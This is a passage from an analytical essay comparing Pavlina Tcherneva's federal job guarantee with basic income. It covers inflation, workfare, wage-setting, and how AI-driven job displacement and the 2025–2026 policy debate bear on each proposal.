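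Tcherneva says that a basic income would not have the same effect on employers. Its supporters disagree, because people with another source of income can turn down bad offers. Basic Income News made this case in a reply to Thomas Davenport and Julia Kirby, two business writers who preferred a job guarantee. It argued that a basic income does not stop anyone from working, gives people time to retrain or look for a suitable job, and helps the minority who would do better outside ordinary employment, such as a programmer who writes free software. It conceded that cash does not guarantee anyone a job, and that people who want a job but cannot find one might be better off with a job guarantee.

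Tcherneva partly agreed. In the interview she said that a basic income might let people leave terrible jobs, "and maybe they should". Her inflation argument depends on people leaving these jobs, and in 2007 she called the first wage rise that would follow desirable. In her account, bad jobs survive only because the inflationary spiral later forces people back into them. If the spiral is weaker than she thought, a basic income would improve bad jobs more than she expected.

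How much a basic income would improve bad jobs depends on its size. A full-time job at $12 an hour pays about $2,080 a month before tax. A worker who left it for a public job at $15 an hour would earn $2,600, but if she left with only a basic income of $1,000 a month, she would have less than half her old pay. With that $1,000 she could refuse extra shifts or spend longer looking for a better job, but she probably could not quit. The grant would have to be much larger to give her the same power to leave as the public job, and large grants carry the greatest risk of inflation.

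The United States came close to testing this during the pandemic. In November 2025, Tcherneva acknowledged that the relief programs had "for a time" allowed people to refuse bad jobs. Employers complained that they could not find workers, but she thought they meant workers who would accept low wages. She called the episode "a temporary respite, not a transformation", because the lousy jobs and inadequate paychecks remained afterward.

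But the relief was temporary. A public jobs program that closed after two years would not have transformed the labor market either, so the return of bad jobs does not show that a permanent basic income would fail to improve them. Part of the relief was extra unemployment benefit, which people lost if they went back to work, and employers were competing for workers at the same time, so the episode also does not prove that a basic income would succeed. It does show that cash can strengthen workers' position, at least when jobs are plentiful.

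### Make-work and workfare

Yglesias called the proposal "make-work", which Tcherneva denied in capital letters. She argued that useful work had been a core principle of the proposal from the beginning, and that some of what the workers produced would go directly to the poor. In slides from 2006, she had already listed the usual criticisms of public employment, including that it was an "administrative nightmare" and "unemployment by another name".

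Tcherneva has a reasonable answer in Plan Jefes. The World Bank found that participants had completed most projects successfully and that poor communities had needed the services. But some people collected the money without turning up, some food kitchens lacked funds and materials, and politicians promised Jefes jobs in return for votes. These are management problems, and a permanent American program would face them on a much larger scale, but they do not make cooking for hungry people or repairing drains pointless.

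It is harder to say whether the job guarantee is workfare. Tcherneva told Gingerich and Simpson that it would become workfare if people had to search for private jobs first, or if the government ended their public jobs once it thought firms were ready to hire them. She rejects both conditions, so her program is not workfare by that definition.

Someone whose unemployment insurance has run out may still have little choice about taking the public job. Without savings or another benefit, her only alternatives are to find another job or go without an income. Tcherneva acknowledged this in 2007, when she proposed combining the two policies. She called the link between income and work a "coercive feature" that would trouble supporters of basic income. By 2014 she was describing the same arrangement as a "principle of participation", under which society supports people and they contribute something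 in return. This sounds gentler, but people without savings or another benefit would have the same options.

### The cash payments she supports

Tcherneva supports some payments that do not require work, such as a child allowance and larger Social Security benefits. According to a summary of her views by Real Progressives, she also supports paid family leave, and she opposes a universal basic income partly because it would give people access to the present economic system while leaving its inequities in place. She told Gingerich and Simpson that paid maternity and paternity leave should not depend on having a job. In her reply to Yglesias, she included people with an "onerous care burden" among those the government should support, along with the young, the retired and the disabled.

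Her 2007 proposal had divided people similarly. It offered an unconditional income to the young, the elderly and the disabled, and offered everyone else hourly pay for community work. Unlike this plan, a basic income would also pay people who already have jobs, which gives them some power to bargain or leave, and healthy adults who do not want a public job.

Some of those adults would be doing useful work anyway. The programmer who gives away his software might qualify for a public wage under the 2007 proposal, but he would have to persuade someone in charge of the program that his project served the community. He could receive a basic income without that approval.

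## 2018 to 2026: automation, AI and whether joblessness is inevitable

Most of Tcherneva's objections to basic income would apply even if technology stopped advancing. But people who expect machines to do most of the work can object that there may soon be too few useful jobs for her proposed job guarantee to offer. Since 2018 she has answered that machines can eliminate jobs without leaving anyone unemployed if the government is willing to hire.

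### "Robots cannot vote"

In an appendix to the 2018 blueprint, Tcherneva answered fifty common questions about the job guarantee, including whether technology makes jobs obsolete. She expected machines to take over many jobs and thought that some of those jobs ought to go, but she also expected new ones to appear, most of them not yet invented. People still paid extra for a teacher in the room despite online courses, she wrote, and hospice care "cannot be done through the television set". Finally, she argued that because "robots cannot vote", a society that wants everyone to have a job can provide one, whatever machines can do.

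The comparison with television is weaker now that an AI system can hold a conversation with a patient. The political point holds up better, since voters could still decide to pay someone to sit with a dying man even if a machine could monitor him for less. But they would have to keep supporting this as the program grew. Tcherneva cites a 2014 YouGov poll in which neither policy had a majority, with 47 percent of Americans supporting a job guarantee, 12 points more than supported a basic income.

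She rejected basic income in the same appendix mainly because people who received it would still want jobs. Her evidence was a 1995 study by Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann, who attributed only 7 to 15 percent of the cost of unemployment to lost income. They measured that cost as lost life satisfaction, so if extra income appears to make people only slightly happier, nearly all the harm of unemployment will seem to come from something else. The study supports her view that cash is not enough, but the exact percentages deserve less weight than she gives them.

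Two years later, in *The Case for a Job Guarantee*, Tcherneva rejected the idea that unemployment is unavoidable and necessary. According to Kumar (2021), in *Book Review*, the book responds to automation by arguing that most jobs are now in services such as care and education, where machines cannot easily replace people. Kumar also complains that the book never explicitly explains why a job guarantee is better than a basic income.

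In Lit Hub's *Pavlina R. Tcherneva*, a 2020 conversation with Andrew Keen for his podcast Keen On, Tcherneva accepted that technology and globalization eliminate some jobs. She said she differed from some advocates of basic income because she thought "unemployment is not inevitable". Her argument is aimed at people like Musk, who want to send out checks because they expect jobs to disappear. Standing, by contrast, defends basic income as a condition of freedom, and his case would hold even if every displaced worker found a new job.

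### Why joblessness would be a choice

Suppose a law firm buys an AI system and needs four paralegals instead of ten. It has no reason to keep the other six, because a private firm hires people only when it expects to profit from their work. Suppose also that old people in the same town need help with meals, and a creek floods every spring because nobody clears it. No business does this work because the people who would benefit cannot pay enough. The federal government can pay the six paralegals to do it, and the firm's AI system does not affect the government's ability to pay. Tcherneva would say that if they remain unemployed, the government has chosen not to hire them, and that giving them a basic income instead would accept that choice and leave the work undone.

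Automation makes part of this argument stronger, because it frees up workers for the government to hire. But the argument shows only that the government can prevent joblessness, not that the paralegals would get jobs as good as the ones they lost. Tcherneva wrote in 2018 that the program did not aim to provide medium- or high-wage work for people such as engineers, accountants and managers. She expected them to find new jobs quickly and to have savings in the meantime. In the 2021 Current Affairs interview *Pavlina Tcherneva on MMT and the Jobs Guarantee*, a host who was a lawyer asked what would happen if he lost his job. She said he could do legal work for a community group at the basic rate, with pay and benefits worth $35,000 to $40,000, and repeated that skilled people are rarely unemployed for long.

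That was a reasonable assumption about ordinary recessions, but AI can do office work, so the people it displaces may be the ones Tcherneva expected to recover on their own. A paralegal who had earned $60,000 a year would lose almost half her pay in a $15-an-hour public job. The paralegal would no longer count as unemployed, but she might still lose her house.

A government that pays a basic income can still hire people, so it is also unfair to say that paying one means accepting joblessness. The paralegal would be better off with both a public job and a basic income than with either alone. Tcherneva's criticism applies to governments that offer cash in place of work. She told Current Affairs that policymakers should design a jobs program "along with an income program", although she meant the income for people who cannot or should not work.

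### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, Tcherneva described what had happened to American jobs as "enshittification", the writer Cory Doctorow's word for the way online platforms get worse as their owners pursue profit. AI had a small part in her account. She thought the AI investment boom could end in a crisis worse than that of 2008, and she complained that landlords used AI to speed up evictions and that companies used it to replace customer service workers. Her concern there was mostly about worse service, and she did not predict mass unemployment from automation.

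By April 2026, Tcherneva was writing of "the relentless advance of AI displacing entire sectors" and making jobs less secure. She listed this among the pressures on working families, alongside private equity's stripping of hospitals and disruptions to food and energy supplies. She did not name the sectors or estimate how many jobs they would lose.

The two papers therefore describe different dangers. If the AI boom ended in a crash, firms would lay off people they might want to rehire a few years later, which is the situation a buffer stock is meant for. If AI succeeded and took over whole sectors, firms would not want to rehire the people it replaced.

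Her plan for the job guarantee changed more than her account of AI did. In 2018 she expected the program to settle at 2 to 10 percent of the labor force, and she suggested tax cuts or investment subsidies to shrink it if the public wanted it smaller. Its workers were not supposed to do work that public employees already did. In 2026 she wrote that a clear line between the job guarantee and ordinary public employment was neither possible nor necessary. She wants public workers to build and staff clinics, nursing homes and childcare centers, and to fill gaps in existing agencies. One of her examples is the federal truck safety agency, which has 350 investigators for roughly 500,000 companies.

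That is good evidence that useful work goes undone, but weaker evidence that a job guarantee could do it, because someone who loses an office job cannot start inspecting trucks a few days later. Tcherneva would provide training and certification, but a program that must offer a job immediately to anyone who asks will always have many people who are not yet qualified for its most valuable work.

She also became more modest about what either policy could do alone. Employers keep labor cheap by setting irregular schedules, withholding benefits and treating employees as contractors, she argued, and neither a basic income nor a job guarantee would stop this if it served only as a stabilizer. Together they could be part of a wider set of policies that included wage laws, enforcement of labor standards and bargaining across whole industries. This was a concession, because in 2007 she had denied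 that a basic income could steady the economy, and here she listed it among the policies that might. But she did not say how large the payment would be or who would get it, and the rest of the paper is about public jobs and services.

### Can the larger program still hold prices steady?

The early job guarantee was meant to keep prices stable by offering everyone the same fixed wage. Collins (2023), in *Review of The Case for a Job Guarantee*, reports that Tcherneva's 2020 book rejected plans with several pay levels. Tcherneva thought they would cause political disputes and compete with other employers for skilled workers, which would weaken the program's effect on prices. Her 2026 paper nevertheless proposes "prevailing rates where applicable", with a guaranteed minimum below them.

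A prevailing wage follows the market. Suppose the guaranteed minimum is $20 an hour and electricians generally earn $40. Under the old plan, an electrician in the program would get $20, and a private contractor could hire her away for much less than $40. Under the new plan, she would get $40, so the contractor would have to offer more, perhaps $42. If other contractors did the same, the prevailing rate would become $42, and the government would have to pay that too. The program would no longer hold down electricians' pay, and in a boom it might help push it up.

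The $20 minimum could still stabilize the lowest wages if Tcherneva limited it to people who need a job immediately and treated the electricians as ordinary public employees. Her 2018 plan had a similar rule that would move work that proved indispensable from the program into regular public employment at higher pay. That limit would preserve the price anchor, but only by restoring the separation that she now says is unnecessary.

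The minimum would also rise. Collins reports that the 2020 book required the wage to increase with productivity rather than inflation. If AI raised productivity by 5 percent a year, a wage of $20 would reach about $32.60 after ten years. This would give workers a share of what AI produces, which supporters of basic income also want. A software company whose output per worker had grown as fast could afford the increase without raising prices, but a nursing home could not if its aides were unable to wash more residents than before.

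Tcherneva told HuffPost in 2020 that the United States had nearly doubled its minimum wage in 1948, close to full employment, without causing inflation. She offered this as evidence that a large increase in the wage floor is safe. The increase, from 40 to 75 cents, took effect in January 1950, when unemployment was above 6 percent. It is therefore weak evidence of what would happen in a boom.

### If machines can do the useful work

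Lewis (2017), who teaches social work at Hunter College, asked whether the government, under a job guarantee designed for downturns, would keep hiring displaced workers indefinitely if machines steadily reduced the number of jobs and no others replaced them.

Tcherneva's 2026 plan implies that a job guarantee would hire everyone who permanently lost work to AI, since the program is permanent and has no upper limit. If AI eliminated 50 million American jobs for good, hiring all those people at $20 an hour would cost about $3.1 trillion a year, or roughly a tenth of current GDP, including the 2018 blueprint's allowances for benefits and materials. Under her theory of money, the government could pay this, and an economy with such productive machines could probably supply what the workers bought.

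Finding useful work for all 50 million workers would be harder. Tcherneva told HuffPost that there is probably no limit to how much people can care for one another. But the United States has a little over 60 million people aged 65 or older, so if all the workers went into elder care, there would be about four workers for every five older people. Many old people would like more company, but few want a full-time companion. The program could also employ people to look after children, plant trees and put on plays. These jobs would absorb many more workers, at least while people did them better than machines.

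Machines may eventually be able to do the public jobs Tcherneva proposes. She suggests that an Uber driver could leave for a public job providing community transport, but a car that can drive itself for Uber can also take a pensioner to the doctor. Flood control could be automated too, as could the physical side of care if robots learn to lift and wash people safely. In 2021 she doubted that a society of leisure was possible because somebody would have to feed the people with their feet up, but in a sufficiently automated economy machines might do that work.

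Tcherneva's best available reply comes from Hyman Minsky, the Levy Institute economist whose work on public employment she builds on. He wanted "to divorce the offer of employment from the profitability of employment". A machine that does a job more cheaply makes the human worker unprofitable to employ, but a public program does not have to make a profit. It can employ a person to read to hospice patients because part of what they want is human company, however well an AI system reads.

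Minsky's distinction does not help when people don't mind whether a person or a machine does the work. In that case, if a robot clears the creek faster and more safely than a crew of former paralegals, the crew's work adds nothing for the town. In 2018 Tcherneva called supplying jobs "for their own sake" a worthy goal. In 2026 she insisted that the work must be useful and objected to readers who thought that what the workers did was secondary. She can hold both positions for now because there is plenty of useful work to do, but she would have to choose between them if machines became capable enough.

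If the jobs only had to be available, the program would simply pay people for turning up. Workers might still benefit, as Rohingya refugees did in the Bangladesh experiment. But most of those refugees were willing to work for a week without pay, so a government could offer the activity and give people the money whether or not they took part.

Joblessness might also hurt less in a society where it was normal. In another article for Basic Income News, Andre Coelho pointed out that retired people are less unhappy than unemployed people, although neither group has a job. He thinks stigma explains the difference, because people expect the old to stop working but blame the unemployed for not having work. But retired people also usually have a secure income, and most have had a career, so we cannot tell from the comparison how a 24-year-old who never expected to work would feel.

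Tcherneva also supports sharing out the available work when there is a shortage, through a lower retirement age and a shorter working week. If the economy needed a quarter fewer hours of labor, cutting the week from 40 hours to 30 would keep the same number of people employed. She wants people to get full-time pay for the shorter week, so a public wage of $15 an hour would have to rise to $20. This seems a better response to gradual automation than inventing tasks to fill 40 hours, but it would not be enough if machines took over nearly all work.

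### Security without a job

Supporters of basic income question whether people's security should depend on work at all. In November 2026, in *AI, the Future of Work*, another article for the Basic Income Earth Network, Mureithi argued that people's security should not depend entirely on their ability to get a job. Mureithi also argued that basic income should exist before a crisis and give everyone a share of the wealth that AI creates, instead of only compensating people who lose their jobs.

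A job guarantee answers part of this, because everyone able to work could get one of its jobs. But it would not give anyone a share of company profits. A wage that rose with productivity would spread some of the gains from AI, but only among people who worked.

Mureithi's main example is a forecast by Andrea Nahles, the head of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, who expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and perhaps to create a similar number. This suggests that the problem would be moving people between jobs, not that jobs are about to run out. A basic income could support them while they retrained, and a public job could give them experience as well as pay.

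### The American debate in 2026

Interest in public jobs has grown along with fear of AI. Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026) reported in October that Ayanna Pressley, a Democratic member of Congress, had reintroduced a resolution for a federal job guarantee with locally run jobs paying at least $25 an hour. Franklin Roosevelt had already proposed a right to a job in his 1944 Economic Bill of Rights, and civil rights leaders took up the cause in the 1960s.

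Full-time work at $25 an hour would pay $52,000 a year, a much better offer to a displaced paralegal than the 2018 blueprint's $31,200. It would also be far more disruptive because, as Tcherneva noted in 2025, almost half of American workers earned less than that hourly wage. The one-time rise in prices that she accepts as a consequence of starting the program could therefore be large.

Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, titled an essay that November "On AI: It's Full Employment, Stupid!" Full employment is a broader aim than a job guarantee. Governments have usually pursued it by encouraging private firms to hire, an approach Tcherneva thinks does too little for the people who most need jobs.

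In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Google DeepMind researchers Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate a wider range of policies, eleven in total, for an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Their criteria include people's welfare and agency, how feasible each policy is, and whether it would last across different scenarios. The last criterion is hard for a job guarantee to meet, because the policy depends on there being useful work for people to do.

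A longer DeepMind study, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, ranks 24 policies and recommends a negative income tax, supported by targeted industrial policy. The ranking comes from an automated evaluation, which can apply the researchers' criteria consistently but cannot provide evidence about an economy that does not exist yet.

A negative income tax pays people whose income is below a certain level, and the payment shrinks as they earn more. With a maximum of $12,000 and a reduction of 50 cents for every dollar earned, a person with no earnings would get $12,000, a person who earned $10,000 would get $7,000, and a person who earned $24,000 would get nothing. Spending would rise automatically when people lost their jobs, so Tcherneva's earlier objection that a basic income costs the same in booms and recessions does not apply. The government would not have to find work for anyone, however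 many jobs AI eliminated, but a paralegal who wanted to work and could not find a job would still be unemployed.
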